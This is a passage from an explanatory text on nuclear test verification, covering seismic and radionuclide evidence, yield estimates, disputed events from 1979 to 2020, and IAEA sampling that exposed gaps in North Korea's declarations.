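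- **First motion.** An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves away from the source in some directions and towards it in others. One clear inward movement therefore rules out a simple explosion. Outward movement at every station does not prove one, because there may have been no station where the ground moved inwards.
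- **Body waves against surface waves.** Seismologists give each event a body-wave magnitude, m<sub>b</sub>, from P waves of about one cycle a second, and a surface-wave magnitude, M<sub>s</sub>, from much slower waves of about one cycle every 20 seconds. A fault is a larger source than a bomb and produces more of the long, slow waves. For the same m<sub>b</sub>, a shallow earthquake therefore has a higher M<sub>s</sub> than an explosion.

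Earthquakes and explosions form separate clusters on a graph of the two magnitudes, and in 1988 this comparison was the most reliable way to tell them apart for shallow events. But some explosions in Nevada fell between the clusters, and below about m<sub>b</sub> 4.5 the surface waves were often too weak for stations outside the country to measure.

An earlier method of telling explosions from earthquakes failed completely. It relied on theorists' prediction that explosions would produce almost none of the waves that shear the ground horizontally, but in the early 1960s some explosions produced strong ones. After that, seismologists gave little weight to any theoretical test until they had tried it on records of known explosions and earthquakes.

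About 183 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more struck Soviet land each year. Even a network that identified 90% of them would leave about 18 unexplained, and a suspicious government could ask to inspect every one. But a government thinking of cheating would have only a one in ten chance that a test of that size would escape identification.

Since then seismologists have learned to compare P waves with S waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 km. Explosions produce relatively strong P waves and earthquakes relatively strong S waves. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US government, reported that this comparison could identify explosions as small as a few tons in some regions. It works less well where the rock absorbs S waves, as in parts of the Middle East, because analysts need a stronger signal to compare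 the two.

None of these methods distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, since both are small, concentrated sources that push outwards. Mining companies use several million tons of explosives a year, but large mine blasts usually consist of a hundred or more small charges that go off in sequence over a wide area, which blurs the signal recognisably. A single chemical blast of more than about half a kiloton would usually leave a crater or other visible damage. Seismologists can therefore be fairly sure that a sharp, contained explosion of several kilotons was nuclear, but they are relying as much on how people normally use explosives as on the seismic waves.

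### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from its body-wave magnitude, using past tests of known size. For Kazakhstan, western China and northern India, the National Research Council gives

m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub>(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for Y gives

Y = 10<sup>(m<sub>b</sub> − 4.45) ÷ 0.75</sup>

North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1. The exponent is −0.35 ÷ 0.75, or −0.47, so the yield is 10^−0.47, or about 0.34 kilotons.

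The calculation helped check governments' claims. According to Physics Today's *What we know about North Korea's nuclear tests*, North Korea had told China to expect 4 kilotons, and Russia's defence minister announced 5 to 15. South Korean and French scientists estimated the yield at 0.5 to 0.8 kilotons, and the US government at less than one. A 4-kiloton explosion would have had a magnitude of 4.9 by the formula. Waves are ten times as large for each whole unit of magnitude, so the explosion's P waves would have been about six times as large as those the stations recorded.

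The constant 4.45 depends mainly on the rock between the explosion and the stations. Old, hard rock carries P waves efficiently. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of their energy, so the same bomb produces a lower magnitude there and the constant is 4.05. The National Research Council groups North Korea with the regions that carry P waves efficiently. The table shows how much the choice of constant changes the estimated yield.

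| Test and magnitude | Yield with the constant for Kazakhstan (4.45) | Yield with the constant for Nevada (4.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, magnitude 4.1 | 0.34 kilotons | 1.2 kilotons |
| 2013, magnitude 4.9 | 4 kilotons | 14 kilotons |
| 2013, magnitude 5.1 | 7.4 kilotons | 25 kilotons |

The material around the bomb also affects the size of the waves, and explosions in water or wet clay produce much larger ones. The multiplier of 0.75 accounts for the practice of burying bigger bombs deeper. For explosions at a fixed depth, the multiplier would be 1, which would raise the 2006 estimate to 0.45 kilotons.

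The 2013 test appears twice in the table because institutions measured its magnitude differently. Columbia University's State of the Planet (2013) reported that Won-Young Kim, a seismologist at the university, used a magnitude of 5.1 and estimated 7.3 kilotons. In the weeks after the test, Arms Control Wonk (2013) collected estimates ranging from 4 to 40 kilotons. One estimate of 20 kilotons used the Nevada constant, and the estimate of 40 came from a German institute that had measured a magnitude of 5.2. The blog advised saying only "several kilotons" or "on the order of ten."

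A government can also weaken the signal on purpose by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The explosion puts less pressure on the cavity walls, so less of its energy goes into seismic waves. The 1988 chapter estimated that a muffled explosion of 1 to 10 kilotons could look like a chemical one of 10 to 100 tons, a hundredfold reduction.

However, such a cavity is hard to dig in secret, and it makes radioactive gas, another trace of a test, more likely to escape. When a bomb is packed tightly in rock, its shock wave heats the surrounding rock, which helps seal in the gas. This does not happen in a cavity. According to a National Academies summary of the 2012 study, even a fully muffled test in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the risk of detection under 10%.

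### What xenon adds

Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything. Most fission products stick to the rock underground, but xenon can seep through cracks for weeks or months. Monitoring stations look for four radioactive forms of it. The half-life is the time in which half the atoms decay, and an "m" after the number marks an atom in an excited state.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 55 days |
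|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours | Effectively none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 1 part in 34 million |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 1 part in 1,500 |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 1 part in 25 |

Xenon-133 goes through about 10.6 half-lives in 55 days, which leaves roughly 0.07% of it (0.5<sup>10.6</sup> ≈ 0.0007). The table leaves out the xenon that continues to form for a while as radioactive iodine from the explosion decays.

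The ratios between the xenon isotopes help show when the gas was produced and whether it came from a bomb or a reactor. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so in a sealed sample the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles about every nine days. A bomb makes all its fission products at once, while a reactor runs for months and accumulates the longer-lived ones as the short-lived ones decay. Fresh gas from a bomb is therefore relatively rich in xenon-135 and xenon-133m. These two isotopes disappear first, so a late sample can still give a date when it is much less useful for ruling out a reactor.

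False positives are common enough to matter. The National Research Council found that a few detections a year fell in the monitoring network's most suspicious category but came from sources other than nuclear tests, such as reactors that make medical isotopes.

### North Korea with and without xenon

The seismic and radioactive evidence from North Korea's 2006 nuclear test agreed. Air samples collected by the United States two days after the test contained radioactive debris, and on 16 October the US government said the debris confirmed a nuclear explosion. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133 two weeks after the test.

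Within two days of the second test, on 25 May 2009, the Columbia seismologists said it was certainly a nuclear bomb, roughly five times the size of the first (State of the Planet (2009)). But the monitoring stations found no xenon to confirm this, as Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reported.

How much the missing gas counted against a nuclear test depends on how often such tests release detectable xenon. The National Research Council judged that xenon from at least half of underground nuclear tests of about a kiloton or more might be detectable beyond the test site. If the figure is exactly half, a nuclear test would leave no detectable xenon 50% of the time, while a chemical explosion would leave none practically every time. Finding no xenon would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds that the explosion was nuclear. If those odds were already 100 to 1,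 because North Korea had announced a test and underground explosions of several thousand tons of TNT are rare, they would fall to 50 to 1.

The third test, on 12 February 2013, at first looked like a repeat of 2009. Ninety-four seismic stations recorded it, and governments had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency then searched the radionuclide station data for three weeks without finding anything significant (JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*).

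On 8 and 9 April a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected unusual amounts of xenon-131m and xenon-133. A Russian station at Ussuriysk found lower levels. CTBTO (2013), the announcement by the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network, dated the fission to more than 50 days before the detection, and the test had taken place 55 days before. Weather data showed that the gas could have come from the test site. It may have seeped through the rock or escaped when workers disturbed the tunnels.

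A reactor was still a possible source of the xenon. The organisation's radionuclide expert, Mika Nikkinen, said that his colleagues were still eliminating other explanations but had no information on a release from a reactor. Later that year, Ringbom (2013) presented an analysis that combined the isotope ratios, the weather and each station's history of background readings, and concluded that the xenon very likely came from the test. The finding changed few minds, because North Korea had said from the start that the explosion was nuclear. Investigators would have needed this evidence much more if the government had denied everything, and they would have had to wait eight weeks for it.

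### The network and the missing inspections

The stations belong to the International Monitoring System, which governments set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The planned system includes 170 seismic stations, which matches the number of control posts the Geneva experts wanted in 1958. It also includes 80 stations for radioactive particles (half of these stations also sample xenon), 60 for low-frequency sound in the air and 11 for sound in the oceans. By April 2013, more than 87% of the system's facilities were running.

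With 38 of its 50 primary seismic stations sending data in 2007, the network had a 90% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere in the world. Detection means that at least three stations record the event, which is enough to locate it. For an explosion in hard rock, magnitude 3.8 corresponds to a yield of 0.22 kilotons where seismic waves travel well and 0.56 kilotons where they travel poorly. Across Europe, Asia and North Africa, the threshold was magnitude 3.4, or 0.09 to 0.22 kilotons. The National Research Council cautioned that proving such a small explosion was nuclear would probably require radioactive debris or a site visit.

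The organisation in Vienna collects and distributes the data but does not accuse anyone. The treaty leaves each government to decide what an event was. The United States has more sensitive national technical means, including aircraft that can fly into a suspected plume, but it keeps much of the resulting evidence secret and so cannot easily use it to persuade others. The shared network lets all members debate an event using the same measurements.

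The United States did not ratify the treaty in 1999, partly because of concern that monitoring would miss small or hidden tests, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). Richards and Kim argued in *Seismic signature* (2007) that the detailed record of North Korea's weak 2006 test undercut this concern.

Disputes continue over possible tests below the thresholds. The Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from radioactive traces that North Korea had carried out small tests in April and May 2010. No one had noticed a seismic signal from either, so he put the yield of the May test at less than 50 tons, or perhaps 200 with some muffling (quoted in Richards 2015). In response, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) asked how large an explosion the nearest stations could have missed. Seismologists later examined a tiny event of 12 May 2010,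 with signals about 3,000 times smaller than those of the 2013 test, and found that its mix of waves looked much more like an earthquake's than an explosion's. The arguments over a flash in 1979 and an alleged Chinese test in 2020 also stem from small or ambiguous signals.

An on-site inspection might settle such a case. The treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. Besides xenon, they would look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in the ground. Its half-life is 35 days, so a third would remain after 55 days.

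But the right to inspect begins only when the treaty enters into force, and all 44 countries on a named list must ratify it first. Several, including the United States, have not done so, and North Korea, another of the 44, has not signed it. The sensors can operate in the meantime because their host countries have agreed to it, but no country has to let inspectors in yet.

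## Nuclear events that governments denied

North Korea announced its nuclear tests. In three other cases, in 1979, 2017 and 2020, instruments recorded possible signs of a nuclear explosion or accident, and every government that might have been responsible denied it or stayed silent.

### The double flash of 1979

At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect above-ground nuclear explosions, which the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited.

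The sensors, known as bhangmeters, measure how the brightness of the scene below changes over thousandths of a second, but do not take pictures. A nuclear explosion in the air gives off a very short flash as the fireball forms. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it is opaque and hides the fireball. Once the shock wave has cooled enough to let light through, the brightness rises to a second, much longer peak. Natural flashes such as lightning do not normally follow this pattern. By the usual count, the Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before this one, all from nuclear tests.

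But the two sensors' readings were not quite consistent. One sensor was more sensitive than the other, so if both were detecting the same distant light, its reading should have stayed a fixed multiple of the other's. During the second pulse, the ratio drifted. A light source close to the satellite could cause that because the sensors would view it from slightly different angles, but an explosion on Earth, more than 100,000 km away, should not.

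In October 1979 a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, according to papers that Burr and Cohen (2016) published in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. A White House panel of scientists gave more weight to the mismatch and concluded in mid-1980 that a small meteoroid had more likely hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. It did not rule out a nuclear explosion.

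*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) re-examined the meteoroid theory. Solar panels covered most of the satellite's surface, and debris knocked off them would mostly have flown away from the sensors' field of view. Wright and De Geer blamed the mismatch between the sensors' readings on the satellite's age, since its background readings were also abnormal in tests after the event. Their explanation is better than a chance meteoroid strike because it relies on a fault that engineers had observed.

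The other evidence came from underwater sound, which can cross oceans. In 1980 the US Naval Research Laboratory analysed hydrophone recordings from that morning. An official of the Defense Intelligence Agency cited signals characteristic of a nuclear explosion at sea, and called the White House panel's report a whitewash. *Report on the 1979 Vela Incident* (Sublette, 2001) places the source of the sound at 47° south, 40° east, near South Africa's Prince Edward Island. The laboratory's full report is still secret, so outsiders know its contents only from letters and summaries.

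American planes searched for debris that would have confirmed a nuclear test, but neither they nor anyone else found any. This is some evidence against a test, but the planes could easily have missed debris from a small explosion over a remote and stormy ocean.

In a second article on the incident, De Geer and Wright (2018) looked for fallout in Australian sheep. A laboratory in Tennessee had been measuring radioactivity in thyroid glands from slaughterhouses for years, and it had found iodine-131 in some sheep slaughtered in Australia in the weeks after the flash. Fission produces iodine-131, which settles on grass and collects in the thyroids of grazing animals. Its half-life is eight days, so only about 7% is left after a month, and old fallout could not have been the source. De Geer and Wright concluded that the sheep could have grazed under the path of a plume from a small test in the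 southern Indian Ocean.

Iodine-131 also comes from reactors and hospitals, so the finding would be weak on its own. It is stronger because it roughly matches the time and place indicated by the flash and the underwater sound. But De Geer and Wright knew the time and place they were trying to match, which makes agreement easier to find than in a blind test.

Most outside specialists who have studied the event in recent years think it was a nuclear test, and they mainly suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel was responsible. No physical trace identifies the country, so the case against Israel rests on who had a bomb, who had ships in the area and what officials said later. Israel has never admitted a test. When President de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme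 in 1993, he said the country had never conducted a test.

Israel and South Africa were both parties to the 1963 treaty, so a test by either would have breached it. Neither country suffered any penalty. The US government has not officially replaced the finding of its 1980 panel.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106 in the air. Reactors produce this radioactive metal, and its half-life is about a year. The amounts were harmless, but hardly any station had detected it before, and no government reported an accident.

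*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson et al., 2019) draws on more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, with contributions from about 70 experts, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Concentrations ranged from a few tenths of a microbecquerel per cubic metre of air to more than 150 millibecquerels, over a hundred thousand times higher. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so even the highest reading meant only about one decay every seven seconds in each cubic metre.

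The readings were not directly comparable because some stations change their filters daily and others weekly. A cloud that passes in one day appears only a seventh as concentrated on a weekly filter as on a daily one. Masson and colleagues therefore estimated how long the cloud had been over each station and corrected the readings.

They could then trace the air backwards, as the Americans had done in 1949. A weather model shows where the air at a station had been in the preceding days. Stations that found ruthenium narrow the search to regions their air had crossed, and stations that found none help rule out others. Romania had the highest readings in Europe and was an obvious candidate for the source, but the ruthenium appeared at sites across the country almost at once, as expected of a cloud from far away. The pattern pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant extracts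 useful materials from spent reactor fuel.

Masson and colleagues estimated that about 250 terabecquerels (250 trillion becquerels) escaped in a single release between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day.

#### What kind of accident

The cloud contained almost nothing but ruthenium. A damaged reactor would also have released iodine, caesium and other fission products, so the ruthenium must have come from a facility that had already separated it from them. Reprocessing plants do this, and ruthenium readily turns into a gas when hot and oxidised.

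A second ruthenium isotope helped date the material. Some stations also detected traces of ruthenium-103, whose half-life is 39 days against 372 for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore halves about every 44 days:

1 ÷ (1/39 − 1/372) ≈ 44

The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls by a factor of about 100,000 over two years. Little ruthenium-103 remained, so Masson and colleagues concluded that the fuel had left its reactor about two years earlier.

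Plants normally let fuel cool for more than two years before reprocessing it. One possible reason for the shorter wait was an order for cerium-144, an isotope with a half-life of 285 days that can only be extracted in quantity from fairly fresh fuel. Mayak had agreed to supply a strong cerium source for a neutrino experiment in Italy, but told the physicists in late 2017 that it could not deliver. Masson and colleagues suggested this connection but did not claim to have proved it.

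A later study, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release consistent with civilian nuclear activities* (2020), tested whether the ruthenium could have come from weapons work. Hopp, Zok and colleagues measured stable ruthenium on air filters from before, during and after the cloud. Natural ruthenium has about 74 atoms of ruthenium-100 for every 100 of ruthenium-101, but fission makes almost no ruthenium-100 directly. In a reactor, ruthenium-100 builds up slowly as other fission products absorb neutrons, so fuel that has spent years in a power reactor contains more of it than fuel removed early to make weapons plutonium. The ruthenium from the cloud matched fuel at the end of its life in a VVER, a Russian type of power reactor, and not fuel used to make weapons plutonium.

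#### The denial

Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns Mayak, denied that the plant had caused the release. Nuclear Engineering International noted in 2019 that neither Mayak nor any other Russian site had reported an incident. Yet Russia's weather service had published readings in November 2017 showing that ruthenium-106 at Argayash, near Mayak, had reached almost a thousand times the previous month's level. Russian officials pointed out that concentrations in Romania had been higher. This does not rule out Mayak, because a narrow plume can miss a nearby station and later pass over a distant one.

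A Russian commission suggested that a satellite carrying ruthenium-106 had burned up in the atmosphere. The International Atomic Energy Agency knew of no such satellite coming down, and ruthenium-106, with a half-life of about a year, would be an odd choice for powering one. A Russian nuclear institute later convened an international commission, which found too little information to verify that any of the suspected activities had caused the release.

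Few specialists outside Russia now doubt that the ruthenium came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, and Mayak is the only plausible candidate there. Air samples cannot show which equipment failed, or whether the managers hid the release or never noticed it. Only the plant's records and staff could settle those questions, and outsiders have had no free access to either.

Russia faced no penalty. The international convention on early notification requires a government to report an accident if the release could matter for radiological safety in another country. The levels abroad were harmless, so even if Russia had admitted the accident, it could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

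### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had used underground cavities to muffle its tests and was preparing more, with yields in the hundreds of tons.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

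DiNanno gave no seismic data. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, said the event occurred at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. Makanchi, a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, detected the signal, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw told the Geneva conference on 23 February that it was a "probable explosion", according to VCDNP (2026), a briefing from a disarmament centre in Vienna.

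#### What the stations recorded

The CTBTO, which runs the international monitoring network, first said it had found no event consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. It looked again once it knew the time. CTBTO (2026), a statement by its head, Robert Floyd, reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said the network could identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, that both events were far below that level, and that the data alone could not establish their cause.

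The formula that seismologists use for this part of Asia gives a rough estimate of the yield. For a magnitude of 2.75, the yield is 10^((2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75), or 10^−2.27, kilotons, which is about 5 tons. Assuming a fixed depth instead gives about 20 tons. Both estimates extrapolate well below the yields of the tests used to derive the formula, but the State Department's estimate of 10 tons falls between them.

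The 10-ton estimate is the yield if the explosion was packed tightly in rock. If China muffled it, the true yield was larger. The table adjusts the estimate using reduction factors from Liang and from Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation*.

| Type of cavity | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield |
|---|---|---|
| Long and tunnel-like | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
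| Large, in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |
| Large, in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tons |

China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so the figure for salt probably does not apply.

SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an assessment from a German foreign policy institute, uses the range of 200 to 400 tons and argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with conventional explosives are weaker. But this reasoning is partly circular. The yield is that high only if there was a muffling cavity, and the main reason to suppose a cavity is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Christopher Wright, an analyst and co-author of the Vela studies, told *Science* that without a cavity, the signal could have come from a chemical explosion of a few tons (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast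 may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

The second event might be independent evidence of a cavity, because a cavity can collapse after an explosion and produce another signal. SWP thinks this is what happened. A collapse should happen at the same place as the explosion, but the coordinates published by the CTBTO put the two events nearly 60 km apart. This distance does not disprove a collapse, because the estimated locations of such faint events can be badly wrong.

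#### What independent seismologists found

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as they usually are in an explosion. But an earthquake sends out P and S waves unevenly, so a single station may lie in a direction where the S waves are weak. NORSAR had only one high-quality station to work with, could not locate the source precisely, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

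Kitov used waveform cross-correlation to look for events that the routine analysis had missed. This method uses the recorded signal of a known event as a template to search for fainter signals of the same shape, and it can find events about ten times smaller than the standard method can. With 76 templates, Kitov searched three days of data from a wide area around Lop Nur and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining and other industrial activity.

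Kitov did not know the alleged time, so he did not test the American claim directly. But the search shows that small events are common in the region, so a faint signal on the right date is weak evidence by itself. The case depends on whether this signal looks like that of an explosion and came from the test site.

CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the accusation. Other analysts have seen new tunnels and drilling rigs at the site, which could be preparations for nuclear tests. But the United States and Russia have done similar work at their own test sites, and the test-ban treaty allows experiments that do not set off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

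A seismic disturbance occurred in the region at 9:18, but everything else about it is disputed. An explosion is plausible, but the public record does not show that it was nuclear or that it happened at the test site. If it was a nuclear test, its purpose is also unclear. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Michigan Public (2026) that China might have harmless reasons for very small tests, such as making sure that a warhead cannot go off by accident. The treaty, as the United States interprets it, would forbid even those tests.

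Better evidence may exist. The United States could have intercepted conversations or collected radioactive gas by plane, but it has not said whether it did. China has a large network of seismometers that it mostly keeps closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told *Science* that Chinese scientists surely have the relevant recordings and that others should encourage China to share them. Inspectors could still look for a cavity with instruments that measure gravity or electrical resistance, but they would be too late to detect argon-37, because more than 50 half-lives had passed by the time of the accusation.

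*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, reports that no other government had confirmed the American claim as of mid-February 2026. In August, SWP still considered the evidence inconclusive, but thought Germany should take the accusation seriously because China had offered no convincing alternative explanation. However, China has little reason to offer one if it did nothing and has no record of the event.

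The known consequences have been modest. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal, amid doubts about whether China was complying with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect muffled tests (Singh, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026).

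## Hidden nuclear sites: satellite images, swipe samples and material accounts

No inspector can demand to visit Lop Nur, because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force, but inspectors looking for hidden bomb material have more power. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let the agency check the declarations. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, the agency compared these declarations with satellite images, dust from walls and equipment, and the quantities in the accounts, and found that each government had left something out. In Iraq, American officials who already believed that the country had forbidden weapons misread satellite images.

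### The age of North Korea's plutonium

A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. Before anyone can use the plutonium in a bomb, a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the spent fuel.

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration. Its officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. They said it came from a few damaged fuel rods from the small reactor at Yongbyon, which they had processed at a nearby plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium. Laboratories could detect a few femtograms (10<sup>−15</sup> grams) of plutonium on these swipe samples.

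Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how the swipes gave dates. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it sets the clock to zero. If a sample now contains x grams of americium-241 and y grams of plutonium-241, it began with x + y grams of plutonium-241, and

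y = (x + y)e<sup>−λt</sup>

where t is the time since separation and λ, the decay constant, is about 0.0485 per year. Solving for t gives

t = −(1 ÷ λ) × ln(y ÷ (x + y))

The table shows what a laboratory would find at the end of 1992.

| Date of separation | Age of sample | Americium-241 for every 100 parts of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 1.5 years | 7.5 |
| Mid-1990 | 2.5 years | 12.9 |
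| Mid-1989 | 3.5 years | 18.5 |

The IAEA's measurements were consistent with plutonium being separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Mixing can distort such dates, since a smear containing equal parts of plutonium separated in 1989 and 1991 would seem to come from 1990. But a single campaign could not have produced this range of ages.

A more serious objection was that North Korean workers had wiped the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so shifted the dates. The IAEA therefore also analysed samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of discrepancy.

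Plutonium isotopes provided a separate check. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel rods, both should have contained the same share of plutonium-240, but they did not. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea had declared.

North Korean officials replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste, and that the inspectors had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. They provided few operating records to support this. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes.

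### What a material balance can catch

The samples showed that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared, but not how much more. The IAEA told the government that the undeclared plutonium could amount to grams or kilograms.

Inspectors normally deal with quantities by drawing up a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the error they expect. In an invented example, a plant starts the year empty, takes in 100 kg of plutonium, ships 60 kg and has 37 kg left, so 3 kg is missing. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a gap at least that large about once in 740 years. If the standard deviation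 is 3 kg, it would show one about once in six years. Inspectors could count AI chips in the same way, with the advantage that chips come in whole numbers.

North Korea's account balanced, since the damaged rods had contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered 90 grams and lost 40 to waste and equipment. Albright considered a 30% loss high but possible for a new plant. But a balance can only reveal missing material that was entered in the account, and the isotopes pointed to fuel that North Korea had left out.

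To estimate the undeclared amount, analysts turned to the reactor's history. Its yearly output of plutonium in kilograms was roughly

P × C × 365 × 0.0009

where P is its thermal power in megawatts and C is the share of the year it ran at full power. At 25 megawatts and 80%, that makes 6.6 kg a year. American officials knew that the reactor had shut down in 1989, for about 70 days by one account and 100 by another. That was long enough to unload at least half the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The samples suggested nearly 0.3 kg of plutonium per tonne, so this fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg, of which the plant could have recovered 6 to 13 kg. That was enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but if North Korea had told the truth, it had only about 100 grams.

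Even without deception, the estimates were rough. Albright estimated that the fuel North Korea unloaded in 1994 contained 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. The margin of error was 8 kg either way, more than enough for one bomb.

### The buried waste sites

Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, which could have revealed how much fuel North Korea had processed. In autumn 1992 member states began giving the IAEA information about two waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared.

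American satellite photographs taken over many years showed changes at North Korean nuclear sites. At one site, early pictures showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of waste stores beside research reactors that the Soviet Union had supplied. Later pictures showed earth and landscaping in its place. The waste store that North Korea had declared nearby was new and almost unused.

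The other site was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys and later ones showed only one, because workers had piled earth around the lower floor. Trenches, perhaps for pipes, had run between the building and the laboratory. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992, before they received the pictures. They saw a one-storey building under military control and had no equipment for finding a basement.

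North Korea had earlier invited the IAEA to visit any site the agency liked, but now it refused access. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the argument. North Korean officials said that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency answered that military sites were not exempt, and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

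On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, which its agreement with North Korea allowed when the government's information was inadequate. The agency's Board of Governors backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called the intelligence an American fabrication. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Board said only that the agency could not verify that North Korea had made no bomb material in secret.

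North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but the following spring it destroyed another source of evidence. Measurements of the reactor's fuel could have shown whether it was the original load from 1986 or a replacement from 1989. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, because rods near the centre receive several times as much radiation as those at the edge. Instead, North Korea unloaded the core around the clock with a new, faster machine and offered samples from the storage pond. By then nobody could tell where in the core a rod had been, and the agency called measurements of those samples meaningless.

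The Board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea left the agency. The United States prepared UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and postpone the question of past plutonium. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and inspectors had still not seen the two sites.

### The disguised reactor at Al Kibar

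In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. The following spring the United States said the building had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. opens dossier on Syrian facility*, American agencies had watched dealings between Syria and North Korea for nearly a decade without reaching a conclusion, until the CIA obtained dozens of photographs taken with a hand-held camera. Some showed what appeared to be the inside of a reactor, with control rods and refuelling ports laid out almost exactly as in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

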